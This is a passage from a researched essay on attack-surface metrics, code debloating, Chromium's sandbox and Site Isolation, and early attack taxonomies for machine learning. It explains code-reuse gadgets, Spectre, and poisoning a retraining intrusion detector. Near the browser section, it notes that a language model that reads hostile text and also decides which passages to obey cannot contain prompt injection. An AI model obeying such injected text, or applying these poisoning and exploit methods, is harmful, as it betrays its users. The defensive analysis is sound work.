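Every Cyrus method runs under the cyrus account, so the server's method score is proportional to that account's damage value. The table uses a value of 4, which gives a total of 343.00. With a value of 5, the same as root's, the total would be 428.75, higher than Courier's 417.67. Cyrus overtakes Courier once the value passes about 4.87. Since the cyrus account can open every user's mail, an organisation that cares mostly about its mail could reasonably rate the account as high as root.

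Manadhata and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the numbers they chose, and Courier scored higher on methods for almost all the values they tried. But they kept equal steps between successive privilege levels, which always put the cyrus account midway between an ordinary user and root. As a result, they never tested the case in which cyrus and root are equally dangerous.

They ran the same test on two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and the older Wu-FTPD, and this time the ranking changed. With a step of 2 between privilege levels and 17 between levels of access rights, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With a privilege step of 17 and an access-rights step of 6, ProFTPD scored 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1,672.1. ProFTPD had the lower score when the privilege steps were small, and Wu-FTPD did when they were large. In the middle range, the ranking depended on the values for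 access rights.

The researchers recommend medium steps between privilege values so that both privilege and access rights affect the outcome. This is sensible, but it isn't evidence that the numbers match real differences in harm. With medium steps, the choice of access-rights values also decides which of these two servers ranks higher.

The Linux trial had shown that the older method depended on an expert. In their 2011 chapter, Manadhata and Wing say that developers with little security expertise can use the new method. The claim holds for much of the listing of resources, which relies on definitions and partly on tools. The claim is weaker for the weights, which they call subjective and impossible to automate. For the mail servers, the researchers based the weights on their own knowledge of the programs and of Unix security.

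### Evidence from bulletins, administrators and patches

To test their choice of dimensions and attributes, Manadhata and colleagues studied 110 Microsoft security bulletins from January 2004 to February 2006. Many bulletins described several flaws or rated a flaw differently for different versions of Windows, so they yielded 202 observations. All 202 mentioned a method that an attacker would use, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. The result for methods was almost guaranteed, because a bulletin describes a flaw in some piece of code and the researchers classed that code as the method.

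They then checked whether a method's attributes predicted Microsoft's severity rating, which runs from low to critical. A regression for ordered ratings gave a coefficient of 0.948 for privilege and −0.584 for access rights, both statistically significant. As the metric assumes, flaws in more privileged code had higher ratings and flaws that required more access had lower ones. However, Microsoft based its ratings on the impact of a flaw and the difficulty of exploiting it. The result therefore shows that privilege and access rights track Microsoft's judgement, but it doesn't measure how often attackers use a flaw. Observations from the same bulletin are also unlikely to be independent, so the sample is effectively smaller than 202.

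The same researchers surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators by e-mail. Of these, 95% agreed that methods and channels belong in the attack surface, and 85% agreed about data. Fewer (70%) accepted the damage potential-effort ratio as a sign of how likely attackers are to use a resource, and 20% did not. Only 45% agreed that a channel's protocol indicates damage potential, and the same share agreed about a data item's type, but these results were not statistically significant.

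Administrators who disagreed said that the danger comes from the method that processes the data, whatever route the data takes. Manadhata and colleagues therefore suggested that the metric might give all channels and all data items the same damage potential. This would simplify the metric, and resources would differ in damage potential only by privilege.

Manadhata and Wing also tested the metric on patches to real programs. A patch that removes a flaw reduces risk, so it should lower the score. Their 2011 chapter reports that a majority of the patches they analysed in open-source software, including Firefox and ProFTPD, did so. This is weaker support than it may seem, because every patch in such a test removes a flaw. Some exceptions are expected because the metric ignores code quality, and a programmer can often correct a faulty line without changing who can reach the method or what privilege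 it has.

Industry also provided anecdotal evidence. The Sasser worm attacked a function that anyone could call in Windows 2000 and XP. Microsoft had restricted the function to local administrators in Server 2003, which in the metric's terms raised the effort needed to attack it, and the worm did not affect that version. The business software company SAP worked with Manadhata and Wing to adapt the method to its Java programs, and the scores for three releases of one component agreed with people's existing opinion of their security. Agreement with reputation had also been the main support for the Linux results, but it cannot reveal cases where the reputation is wrong.

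In 2007 Manadhata and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested the steps of the method but not any particular score, and they planned to compare scores with real attacks on the same systems. The studies described in Manadhata and Wing's 2011 chapter do not include that comparison. They give some reason to think that privilege and access rights matter, but they do not show whether a server that scores 417.67 suffers more break-ins than one that scores 343.00.

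## 2003–2023: turning features off and deleting code

Howard and his successors measured attack surfaces so that engineers could make them smaller. In his 2004 article, Howard advised developers to run less code by default, let fewer untrusted people reach the code that does run, and limit the damage if someone exploits it. He reasoned that any code may contain a vulnerability and that attackers keep inventing new kinds of attack. Integer overflow attacks, for example, were almost unknown in 2000, so a careful review that year could easily have missed the flaws they exploit.

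### Four ways to shrink the surface

The simplest method is to disable a feature by default. Howard's rule of thumb was to turn off anything that fewer than 80% of customers use, and make it easy to turn back on. Windows Server 2003 disabled by default PCT, an encryption protocol left over from the years when US export law restricted cryptography. When a flaw in PCT became known in 2004, Server 2003 contained the faulty code but did not run it by default.

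Another method is to raise the level of access an outsider needs to reach a feature. When Microsoft turned on the Windows XP firewall by default, it risked breaking home networks in which one computer shared its files and printer, so it kept the necessary ports open, but only to machines on the same local network.

Running software with fewer privileges limits the damage when an attack succeeds. A flaw in Crystal Reports, a program for producing business reports, let attackers read and delete files through a web page. Microsoft's ASP.NET software ran such pages under an account with few privileges, so on those servers attackers could read files but not delete them. The flaw was still serious, because the readable files included password data that attackers could try to crack elsewhere.

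Finally, developers can delete the code. Microsoft removed a little-used component for running Unix-style programs from Windows XP and Server 2003, so a flaw later found in it affected neither system.

All these methods can break things people rely on. Tighter settings for Internet Explorer in Server 2003 stopped Windows Update from working until Microsoft adjusted them. Howard therefore advised developers to reduce the surface early, before other features come to depend on the parts they want to remove.

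### Sasser and SSL 2

The Sasser worm of 2004 exploited a flaw in LSASS, the Windows component that handles logins. Some of the logging code in LSASS copied incoming messages into a fixed-size block of memory without checking their length. An attacker could take over the machine by sending a message too long for the block.

Microsoft's *Why Sasser did not infect Windows Server 2003* explains that Server 2003 contained the faulty code that the Sasser worm exploited, but only local administrators could use it. This restriction kept the worm out even on machines with the firewall off. The code belonged to a tool for setting up login servers, so nobody else needed it.

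In its security bulletin, Microsoft (2004) rated the flaw critical on Windows 2000 and XP but low on Server 2003. The update corrected the length check and deleted the vulnerable code from XP and the desktop edition of Windows 2000, which had never needed it. Owners who could not update immediately could create the log file and make it read-only, which kept the faulty code from running.

Of the 14 flaws covered in the same bulletin, Windows 2000 had 12, five of them rated critical, and Server 2003 had seven, three of them rated critical. This fits Howard's lower score for Server 2003, but the bulletin does not separate the effect of better code from that of safer defaults.

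In a similar case, Mozilla (2007) disclosed memory flaws in the library that Firefox used for SSL 2, an old protocol for encrypting web traffic. A malicious website could trigger one of them by presenting a certificate with too short a key. The attack seemed possible but unreliable in Firefox 1.5, where users had to untick a box to turn SSL 2 off. Firefox 2.0 had it off by default, so the attack could work only if someone had turned it back on through a hidden setting. Mozilla had disabled the protocol because of other weaknesses, so the protection against these flaws was incidental. It still fixed the code in version 2.0.0.2.

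In both cases the defaults protected people who had done nothing to protect themselves. But both are success stories that the vendors told afterwards, and they do not show how often a disabled feature would have been harmless, or how often attackers instead used one that was still on.

### Why deletion works in a program

A disabled feature stays on the machine, and a change of settings can turn it back on. Deleting its code is more thorough. A compiler translates each function into machine instructions in the program's *binary*, the file that the computer runs. Other code runs the function by jumping to the address of those instructions. If the instructions are missing, no input can make the program run the function, and an attacker who wants the same effect has to produce it some other way.

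Engineers can also check that a function has been deleted by searching the binary for it. Developers who try to train a skill out of a language model can't check this way, because the model has no list of functions to search.

Large programs often contain a lot of code that a given owner doesn't need. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had more than 11,000 configuration options by 2013. Distributors such as Ubuntu and Red Hat don't know what each customer will need, so they turn on as many options as they can. This exposes customers to flaws in features they never use. One such flaw, in a rare type of network connection called reliable datagram sockets, let attackers read and change the kernel's memory.

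*Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring* (Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool they built to choose the options automatically. It records which parts of the kernel run while the machine does its normal work, finds the options that include those parts, and builds a new kernel with only those options. The tool doesn't edit the kernel's source code, so it can't introduce new mistakes there.

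To measure the benefit, the researchers used a *call graph*, a map of which functions call which others. They marked the *entry functions* that an attacker can call directly and the *barrier functions* that stop the attacker, usually by checking for a permission the attacker lacks. The attack surface consists of every function that an attacker can reach from an entry function through a chain of calls without meeting a barrier. This includes the indirect entry points that Manadhata and colleagues had been able to trace only in part. The simplest score adds up a value μ for each function *f* in the surface:

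AS = Σ μ(f)

The value assigned to a function can be its length in lines, a measure of how many branches it has, or 1 if it has had a published flaw in the past seven years and 0 otherwise. Kurmus and colleagues applied their measures to two kinds of attacker: one who could attack any part of the running kernel, including modules it might load later, and one who controlled only a program without special permissions.

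They tested the tool on a web server and on a workstation that shared files over a network. Tailoring reduced the attack surface by about 50% to 85%, with no loss of speed or stability. These percentages measure the reduction in code that an attacker can reach, and the share of attacks prevented could be quite different. The researchers point out that counting past flaws doesn't reliably measure that share either, because people search some parts of the kernel harder than others, and a function with many past flaws may since have had a thorough review.

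### Gadgets: new uses for old code

*Debloating* is the automatic removal of code that a given user of a program does not need. To show that it improves security, several research groups counted *gadgets*, fragments of a program that an attacker can repurpose.

Modern systems can refuse to run instructions from memory that a program can write to, so an attacker who inserts new code can't simply run it. In a *code-reuse attack*, the attacker instead controls the order in which the program's existing instructions run. A gadget is a short sequence of these instructions that ends in a return, or in a jump or call whose destination the attacker can influence. The attacker chains gadgets together to build a new program. Disabled code can also supply gadgets if it is still in memory, which is another reason to delete it.

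Some gadgets arise by accident because instructions on Intel-type processors vary in length, so the same bytes can mean different things depending on where the processor starts reading. *Is Less Really More?* (Brown and Pande, 2019) gives an example from libcurl, a library for transferring data. The bytes 48 83 c4 18 5b 5d c3 adjust a pointer, restore two saved values and return. If the processor starts at the fourth byte, 18 5b 5d becomes a subtraction that changes a value in memory before the same return.

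Deleting code can create gadgets as well as remove them. When Brown and Pande cut eight lines from one libcurl function, the compiler merged three blocks of instructions into one and reordered them. Among the gadgets made from the compiler's intended instructions, two survived, one disappeared, and two new ones appeared.

Brown and Pande then tested two debloating tools on a larger scale. CARVE relies on developers to mark which lines belong to which feature. They used it to make three versions of each of four packages (libmodbus, Bftpd, libcurl and Mongoose), removing a few of the marked features, a moderate number, or nearly all of them. CHISEL repeatedly deletes pieces of a program and checks that the rest still passes a set of tests. They used it on nine small utilities, including tar and grep. The two tools together produced 21 trimmed programs.

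The number of gadgets fell in all 21 programs. But according to the paper's results table, new gadgets made up between 33% and 72% of the total afterward, and more than half in 10 programs. (The paper's text gives a minimum of 35% and a majority in 12.) In 14 programs, the new gadgets included special-purpose ones, which attackers use for tasks such as calling the operating system or moving from one gadget to the next.

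Brown and Pande also counted how many of 11 types of operation, such as adding numbers or loading a value, an attacker could perform with the remaining gadgets. A practical attack of the kind they considered needs all 11.

| Program | Tool | Fall in gadget count | New gadgets among those left | Operations available, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tar | CHISEL | 84% | 57% | 5, then 3 |
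| grep | CHISEL | 36% | 72% | 5, then 3 |
| Mongoose, few features removed | CARVE | 2% | 33% | 7, then 7 |
| Bftpd, moderate removal | CARVE | 16% | 41% | 6, then 7 |
| libcurl, most features removed | CARVE | 40% | 58% | 9, then 10 |

The last two rows show the problem with counting gadgets. An attacker had fewer to choose from but could do slightly more with them. In four of the 21 programs, the range of operations available to an attacker increased on at least one of three lists, which were this one and two stricter or broader ones.

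Removing more code did not always give a better result. After light trimming, libcurl had one more gadget for calling the operating system than before. Brown and Pande then restored two families of network protocols they had removed, and the new version had fewer of these gadgets than the original. It gained one gadget of another type, but that gadget duplicated one the attacker already had.

### Ten tools on twenty programs

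Four years later, Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023), in *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, tested ten tools on 20 programs, from small utilities to the web server nginx. They had built two of the tools, but this does not seem to have biased the results in their favor, since one of the two produced no trimmed programs.

On the ten more complex programs, only 22% of attempts produced a version that could complete a performance test. CHISEL appeared to succeed on five of these programs because it had left them unchanged.

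To check the 90 trimmed programs that had passed the performance test, the researchers wrote DIFFER, a tool that gives the original and trimmed programs the same input and compares their outputs. It found errors or crashes in 25 of the 90. Another 39 still had features that the debloating tool was supposed to remove. That left 26 sound programs, or 13% of all attempts. Of these, 20 came from two tools that only remove library functions a program never calls, and six came from the eight tools that can remove features.

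Part of the difficulty is telling a tool which code to keep. Many tools keep whatever code runs during a set of example tasks, so the examples have to include rare errors and security checks. If the examples were ordinary mail, a tool might delete OpenSMTPD's code for rejecting invalid addresses, because ordinary mail rarely uses it.

The security results were also weak. On average, most tools barely changed what an attacker could do with the gadgets, and one tool, Trimmer, noticeably increased the range of possible operations on complex programs. The clear improvement was in *gadget locality*, the share of gadgets that stay unchanged at the same address. It was zero in 109 of the 136 trimmed programs examined, so a code-reuse attack written for the original would fail on them. An attacker who gets a copy of the trimmed program can still write a new attack for it.

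Earlier studies had counted the known flaws that each tool removed, but Brown and colleagues chose not to. Patching a known flaw is usually easier and safer than debloating. Debloating removes an unknown flaw only if it is in code the user doesn't need, and nobody can tell whether that has happened. The count therefore depends more on what the user needs and where the flaws are than on how good the tool is.

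### Where vulnerabilities are found

Manadhata and Wing had checked whether repairing a flaw lowers a program's score. In *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*, Theisen, Herzig and colleagues (2015) used crash reports to test whether flaws are concentrated in the attack surface. When a program crashes, the system can save a *stack trace*, a list of the functions that were active at the time. The researchers expected these traces to reveal code that outside activity can reach, including indirect entry points.

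Theisen (2016), in *Reusing Stack Traces*, reports that 48.4% of Windows 8 binaries appeared at least once in a sample of 10 million crash traces, and that these binaries contained 94.8% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixed over the same period. On average, a binary that appeared in a crash trace had about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as one that did not. A later study, *Risk-based attack surface approximation*, found that the 15.8% of Firefox files that appeared in crash traces contained 73.6% of the vulnerabilities, or about 15 times as many per file as the rest.

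These associations are strong, but they don't prove that exposure causes flaws. Large files have more places for both crashes and vulnerabilities, and people look harder for flaws in code that crashes often. The method also leaves out exposed code that has not crashed.

Predicting which binaries are vulnerable was much harder. Theisen reports that a model built to do this with the Windows data had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.04. If 100 binaries were vulnerable, such a model would flag about six binaries, four of them correctly, and miss the other 96 vulnerable ones.

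In *Beyond the Attack Surface* (2016), Munaiah and Meneely used the call graph to measure how close each function is to the attack surface. They also applied a version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to estimate how likely a random path through the program is to reach each function. According to a CPS-VO project report, *Attack Surface and Defense-in-Depth Metrics* (2016), their models predicted vulnerabilities significantly better than code length alone.

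### Code that outsiders can reach and owners do not need

The Windows 8 figures suggest a limit to what deletion can achieve. If Microsoft had deleted every binary that never appeared in a crash, it would have removed more than half of the binaries but only about 5% of the known vulnerabilities. The other 95% were in binaries that ran on customers' machines. Many of those binaries do work that customers need, and debloating cannot remove flaws from the code that does it.

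The best candidates for removal are features that outsiders can reach but owners do not use, such as SSL 2, PCT and reliable datagram sockets. The most reliable tools in the 2023 comparison instead removed library functions that the program never calls. Brown and colleagues note that attackers could exploit flaws in these functions only in extreme or contrived situations.

Attacks that depend on removed or disabled code will therefore probably fail. But the size of the reduction in attack surface is a poor guide to how many flaws remain or how hard they are to exploit, because an 84% fall in gadgets or a 50% cut in reachable code may still leave the one route an attacker needs.

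## 2008–2021: how browsers run code they cannot trust

An administrator can switch off an old encryption protocol, but a web browser can't simply close its largest entry point, because that is the feature its users want. Almost every website sends the browser a page to display and programs to run, usually in JavaScript, and the browser runs them without knowing whether their authors are honest. *A new approach to browser security* (2008), from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, acknowledged that developers could hardly make such a large program free of mistakes, so the project set out to limit what an attacker could do with one.

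### The same-origin policy

A user may have a bank's website open in one tab and a stranger's in another. Browsers keep the two apart by means of the *same-origin policy*, which developed piecemeal until Barth (2011), in *The Web Origin Concept*, set out its principles as a proposed internet standard. An *origin* consists of the scheme (such as http, or https for encrypted traffic), the host name and the port number. Two addresses have the same origin only if all three match:

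| Scheme | Host | Port | Path | Same origin as the first row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| http | example.com | 80 | / | (first row) |
| http | example.com | 80 | /path/file | Yes |
| http | example.com | 8080 | / | No |
| http | www.example.com | 80 | / | No |
| https | example.com | 443 | / | No |

The scheme matters because anyone who controls the network, such as the operator of a public Wi-Fi hotspot, can alter an unencrypted page. If the encrypted and unencrypted versions of a site had the same origin, the altered page could read the encrypted one.

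A script can use everything in its own origin but generally can't read data from other origins. Websites depend on each other's material, so browsers allow some exceptions. A page may display images and frames from other origins, run their scripts and send them requests. Some of these exceptions leak a little information. For example, a page that displays an image from another site can read the image's height and width.

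An included script runs with the authority of the page that includes it, wherever the script came from. A page's origin therefore identifies the site responsible for the page, even if that site didn't write everything on it. If a forum copies a visitor's comment into its pages without removing any code in it, that code can act with the forum's full authority. This flaw is called *cross-site scripting*, and the same-origin policy can't prevent it because the browser receives the comment from the forum's origin.

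### One malicious page, two processes

The policy works only if the code that enforces it works. In 2008 Firefox and Safari each ran as a single *process* (a running program with its own area of memory), usually with all the user's privileges. An attacker who exploited a flaw anywhere in the browser could read the user's files or install software.

In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis describe how Chromium divided the browser's work between two components. A *renderer* reads the page, decodes its images, runs its scripts and draws the result. The *browser process*, which they call the browser kernel, manages windows, files, cookies, saved passwords and network connections. The renderer runs in a *sandbox*, which limits what a program can do even after an attacker takes control of the program. Chromium ran roughly one renderer per tab.

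The design assumes an attacker who knows of an unpatched flaw and can use it to run code in the browser. The attacker also needs a website and visitors, and both are cheap. Barth and colleagues estimated that a domain name, a valid certificate and a host together cost about $5, and in an earlier study they attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50.

Suppose the flaw is in the image decoder and the user opens the attacker's page. The browser process fetches the page and passes it to a renderer, which requests the image and starts to decode it. The attacker's code then takes over the renderer and tries to read the user's financial records. Windows checks a process's *security token* before letting it open a file, and Chromium restricts the renderer's token so that almost every check fails. But the sandbox had gaps. Windows didn't apply these checks to drives with the file system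 common on USB sticks, so the attacker could read and change files on those drives.

The attacker's code can also send requests to the browser process, which rejects any for a local file's address because ordinary renderers may fetch only web addresses. The browser process lets the code upload only files that the user has chosen for the code's renderer in a dialog box or dragged onto the page. This resembles Hardy's capabilities, since the user's choice both identifies the file and grants permission to send it. The code also can't record what the user types in other programs, because the browser process receives the keystrokes and forwards only those meant for the page.

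But the 2008 design protected the user's computer much better than the user's online accounts. If the code requested a page from the user's bank, the browser process fetched it. The renderer enforced the same-origin policy, so an attacker who controlled the renderer could act as any website, take its cookies and read every password saved in the browser. Barth and colleagues excluded this kind of theft from their security goals because they wanted existing websites to keep working.

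### How many flaws the split would have contained

To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues examined 129 flaws patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008, and asked where each would have been in Chromium. Of the 54 that let an attacker run code, 38 (70.4%) would have been in the renderer, where the sandbox could contain them. Another 11 would have been in the browser process. The remaining five were in Internet Explorer, and four involved ActiveX plug-ins.

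The designers made this estimate themselves, using flaws from other companies' browsers. A flaw counted as contained even if it let an attacker take over the user's web accounts. The figure therefore supports the claim that most of the dangerous flaws were in code that Chromium sandboxed, but it doesn't show that 70% of attacks would have failed.

A larger sandbox would not have helped much with the rest. Eight of the 11 flaws in the browser process came from requests to the operating system that contained badly checked input, and some part of the browser has to make those requests. The flaw in OpenSMTPD was similar.

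The team also had an unplanned test before the first public release, when they discovered that the renderer's XML library would follow references to outside files. A malicious page could therefore request the contents of the computer's password file. The renderer passed the request on unchecked, but the browser process blocked it because it referred to a local file. A reference to another website still worked.

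The browser process was part of the trusted core and had about 700,000 lines of code, compared with about a million in the renderer. Anderson had wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely, and this was too much code for that. The designers instead kept the browser process's decisions simple and gave it as little web content as possible to interpret. It sent even the small icon that a site displays in the browser's window to a renderer for decoding, then copied the resulting grid of pixels to the screen.

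### Removing plug-ins

Plug-ins, add-on programs such as Flash Player, were a large gap in the design. By default they ran outside the sandbox with the user's full privileges, because websites relied on plug-ins that wrote files or used the webcam. An attacker who exploited a flaw in Flash could install malicious software without escaping the sandbox.

Browser makers dealt with this partly through ordinary attack surface reduction. In slides for a 2019 University of Washington lecture, Reis lists moving Flash and PDF files into the sandbox, ending support for an old plug-in interface called NPAPI, and phasing out Flash. As with SSL 2, outsiders could reach these features, and websites could eventually work without them. Browser makers could not phase out HTML or JavaScript.

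Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) write in *Site Isolation* that as plug-ins disappeared, attackers increasingly turned to the renderer to steal data from other websites. A malicious page could load a bank's page in a frame, and Chrome would put both pages in the same renderer. Between 2014 and 2018, Chrome received reports of 94 bugs that let one site get around the same-origin policy and read another site's pages.

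### Spectre and Site Isolation

Google was already working to run each site in a separate process when researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks in January 2018. Spectre takes advantage of the way processors work ahead. Suppose a program checks that a position is inside a list before reading it. While waiting for the result, the processor may guess that the position is valid and read whatever is there, which may be secret. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the value, but the read has left a trace in the *cache*, a small store of recently used data. The attacker works out the value by measuring which data now loads quickly.

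JavaScript on a web page could read another site's data from the renderer's memory even if the renderer's same-origin check was correct. Chromium's *Site Isolation* points out that this attack needs no bug in Chrome, so the browser's developers had no faulty code to fix.

Browser developers first made the browsers' clocks less precise, but attackers had other ways to measure time and could amplify the timing differences. Developers also changed the JavaScript compiler, but this slowed some programs by up to 15% and could not block every variant of the attack. Reis and colleagues therefore assumed that a page might read anything in its own process, and moved other sites' data out of that process.

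Under *Site Isolation*, each renderer handles pages from only one site. If a news page contains a frame from an advertising company, the page and the frame run in separate renderers. The browser process records which site each renderer belongs to and blocks its access to other sites' cookies and saved passwords. A renderer that requests them has probably malfunctioned or been taken over by an attacker, so the browser process can shut it down.

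A "site" here is the scheme plus the registered domain, which is broader than an origin, so mail.example.com and shop.example.com can share a renderer. Up to 13.4% of page loads used an old feature that changes a page's origin while the page is open, and separating pages by origin would have broken some of those pages.

The browser process also has to keep other sites' confidential data from entering a renderer that requests it as if it were an image or script. Chrome blocks web pages and the common data formats JSON and XML, but many servers label their files wrongly. Blocking based on the label alone would have stopped 20% of responses, so Chrome also checks the beginning of the file, which reduces the share of responses blocked to less than 1%. When the check is inconclusive, Chrome lets the file through, so some confidential data may still reach the wrong renderer.

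The project took five years and added or changed about 450,000 lines of code. Reis and colleagues measured its cost among Chrome users on Windows:

| Measure | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Renderers, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Total memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |

Overall, memory use rose by 9% to 13%. It rose less than the number of processes because each process did less work. In the uncommon case where the only page open needed ten renderers, memory use rose by 89%.

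Chrome 67 turned on Site Isolation for all sites on desktop computers, while Chrome 77 on Android covered only sites that users log into, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. Mozilla began to introduce its own version in Firefox in 2021. Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze said that separate operating system processes were the only way to get the necessary memory protection (quoted in The Hacker News, 2021).

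In the six months after the desktop release, Chrome received two reports of bugs that bypassed the same-origin policy, compared with nine in the previous six months. Site Isolation also contained those two bugs. The numbers are small and count reports rather than attacks, but they are consistent with the purpose of the design.

Researchers then found bugs in the new barriers, including one that let an attacker's page share a renderer with the page it targeted. Oskov said in PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code* that the team had also fixed bypasses in features for payments and live connections. Images remained exposed because pages routinely display them from other sites. Site Isolation also relies on the operating system and the processor to keep processes apart, and some attacks related to Spectre can read data across processes.

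### The Rule of 2

Chromium's developers needed a way to decide which new code belonged in a sandbox. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which dates from 2019 according to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, tells them to combine no more than two of these properties:

- **Untrustworthy input:** data from a source that the browser can't verify, in any format complex enough for a programmer to make mistakes in reading it.
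- **An unsafe language:** one such as C or C++, in which a mistake can make the program read or overwrite the wrong part of its memory.
- **High privilege:** the permissions of the browser process, for example, which can do almost anything the user can.

The security team will generally reject a new feature that has all three. A developer can fix the design by removing one of them:

| Change | Property it removes | Example |
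|---|---|---|
| Use a memory-safe language | Unsafe language | Chromium's JSON reader, now in Rust |
| Move the code into a sandbox | High privilege | The tool that inspects downloaded ZIP files |
| Verify the sender cryptographically | Untrustworthy input | Updates from Google |
| Convert the data to a simple format in a sandbox first | Untrustworthy input, for the privileged code | A PNG image reduced to a grid of pixels |

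Chromium used the last method for site icons in 2008. PNG files are complicated, and the code that reads them has had memory errors. If a malicious PNG takes over the sandboxed decoder, the attacker can send the browser process only a block of pixels and its dimensions, which are much easier to check than a PNG.

The rule mainly addresses memory errors, so a design can follow it and still be insecure. A faithful Rust rewrite of OpenSMTPD could have kept the faulty address check, because the mistake was in the program's logic. Chromium acknowledges that some of its older code breaks the rule, including the Windows network process, which is written in C++ and has no sandbox by default. Meta later published a similar rule for AI agents, which Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces.

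### Flaws that attackers still exploit

The sandbox reduces the harm from memory errors but doesn't remove the errors themselves. Chromium's *Memory safety* examined 912 security bugs of high or critical severity since 2015 and found that about 70% were memory errors. Half of these were *use-after-free* bugs, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up.

By 2021 the Chrome team no longer thought isolation was enough. Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021) says that sandboxing, Site Isolation and automated bug-hunting are still Chrome's main defences, but that "they are reaching their limits".

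Attackers continue to find usable flaws. *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google had patched eight Chrome *zero-days* in 2026 by 10 November. Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (International Business Times, 2026) also gives eight for 2025, but *New Chrome Zero-Day (CVE-2026-2441) Under Active Attack* (The Hacker News, 2026) says that the 2025 figure includes flaws that had only been demonstrated.

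These figures count exploited flaws, not escapes from the sandbox. The seventh flaw of 2026, for example, let an attacker run code "inside the sandbox", according to Google's description, quoted in Help Net Security's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026). To reach the user's files, the attacker would need at least one more flaw, for example in the browser process or the operating system. Security researchers call such a combination an *exploit chain*. Google gave no details of the attacks, so the count doesn't show how many attackers had a complete chain and how many settled for the data in one renderer.

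A sandbox therefore makes an attack more expensive, because the attacker has to find and maintain several flaws instead of one. Well-funded attackers may be able to afford that. The count also doesn't measure how many other attackers gave up.

### What containment depends on

The browser can confine untrusted code partly because each page has an origin that its author can't choose. The browser takes the origin from the address it contacted, and on an encrypted connection it also checks the site's certificate. A page from attacker.com can claim in its text to come from a bank, but its origin is still attacker.com. The protection weakens when a site mixes material from several authors under one origin, as in cross-site scripting.

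The policy is also precise enough for a program to apply. The browser only has to check whether two origins match, not whether a page seems honest or what its author intended. Protection is weaker where the rules are less exact. For example, Chrome has to guess whether a wrongly labelled file is a script or confidential data, and it lets doubtful cases through so that websites keep working.

Finally, the component that enforces the policy should not interpret the content it controls. The 2008 design followed this principle for files, because the browser process decided which ones a renderer could have, but not for websites, because the renderer both read hostile pages and enforced the rules between them. Site Isolation moved much of that enforcement to the browser process. The separation is still incomplete, because the privileged browser process must read some untrusted data, such as messages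 from a renderer that an attacker may control.

A language model lacks this separation, even if the software around it tracks which website each passage in the context window came from. If a developer relies on the model to decide which passages it may obey, the same component reads the hostile text and enforces the rule, as the renderer did in 2008. Site Isolation can't solve this for a browser driven by an AI agent, because the agent may need to read pages from several sites together.

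## 2006–2018: the first attack-surface maps of machine learning

Browser designers have to assume that attackers write some of the pages a browser displays. Spam filters and intrusion detectors are even more exposed, because they are built to examine hostile material. By the mid-2000s researchers were building these programs with machine learning, and some began to ask what an attacker could do to the learning itself.

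### Attacks on a system that learns

In their running example, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, use an intrusion detector, a program that classifies each event on a network as normal or as an intrusion. An intrusion targets a computer, whereas an *attack*, in their usage, targets the learning system that is supposed to notice intrusions. They classify attacks by three properties:

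| Property | Kind of attack | In the intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: alters the training data | Sending traffic that teaches the detector to accept an exploit |
| Influence | Exploratory: leaves training alone | Probing for exploits that the detector already misses |
| Specificity | Targeted | Getting one chosen exploit through |
| Specificity | Indiscriminate | Getting any exploit through |
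| Security violation | Integrity | The detector classifies an intrusion as normal |
| Security violation | Availability | The detector makes so many errors that its owner turns it off |

In a causative attack, an attacker can change what the detector does without touching its code, by sending it traffic to learn from. Howard's list of sockets and services has no close equivalent. The risk is greatest when the system keeps learning after release, because gradual changes are hard to notice.

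Barreno and colleagues calculated how much effort one such attack takes. Their detector averages past events, accepts any new event within a fixed distance *R* of that average, and then retrains on the events it accepted. The attacker's exploit lies outside this region, so the attacker sends events at the edge nearest the exploit. The detector accepts them, and retraining moves its average towards the exploit.

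If the average already rests on *n* events, one more event at the edge moves it by R/(n + 1). Each new event therefore has less effect than the one before, and the cost grows exponentially with distance. If the detector starts with *N* genuine events, moving its centre by *D* times the radius takes at least this many attack events:

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 genuine events, a shift of one radius takes about 1,700 attack events and a shift of three radii about 19,000. Saltzer and Schroeder had doubted that anyone could calculate an attacker's effort for most protections. The calculation is possible here because the detector is simple, which is why Barreno and colleagues chose it. They also assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm and supplies all the new data.

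### From sensor to action

Ten years later, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, drew the attack surface as a pipeline. Earlier work had mostly examined learning algorithms in isolation, but this map also includes the equipment that collects the data and the system that acts on the result. They illustrate it with a self-driving car and an intrusion detector:

| Stage | Self-driving car | Intrusion detector |
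|---|---|---|
| Collect the input | A camera records video | A monitor records network events |
| Process it | Software extracts pixels | Software extracts traffic flows |
| Run the model | The output means "stop sign" | The output means "network attack" |
| Act on the output | The car stops | The network blocks later traffic from that address |

An attacker can interfere at any stage, for example by altering what the camera sees, corrupting the model, or changing its output before it reaches the brakes. An attacker can also interfere with the collection and checking of training data. Papernot and colleagues consider attacks on confidentiality too, which extract the model itself or private information about the people in its training data.

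They treat the attacker's knowledge as separate from the attack surface. An insider may have a copy of the intrusion detector's model, while an eavesdropper sees only network traffic. The insider is the stronger attacker, but both face the same surface. Manadhata and Wing had also left the attacker's skill and equipment out of their definition.

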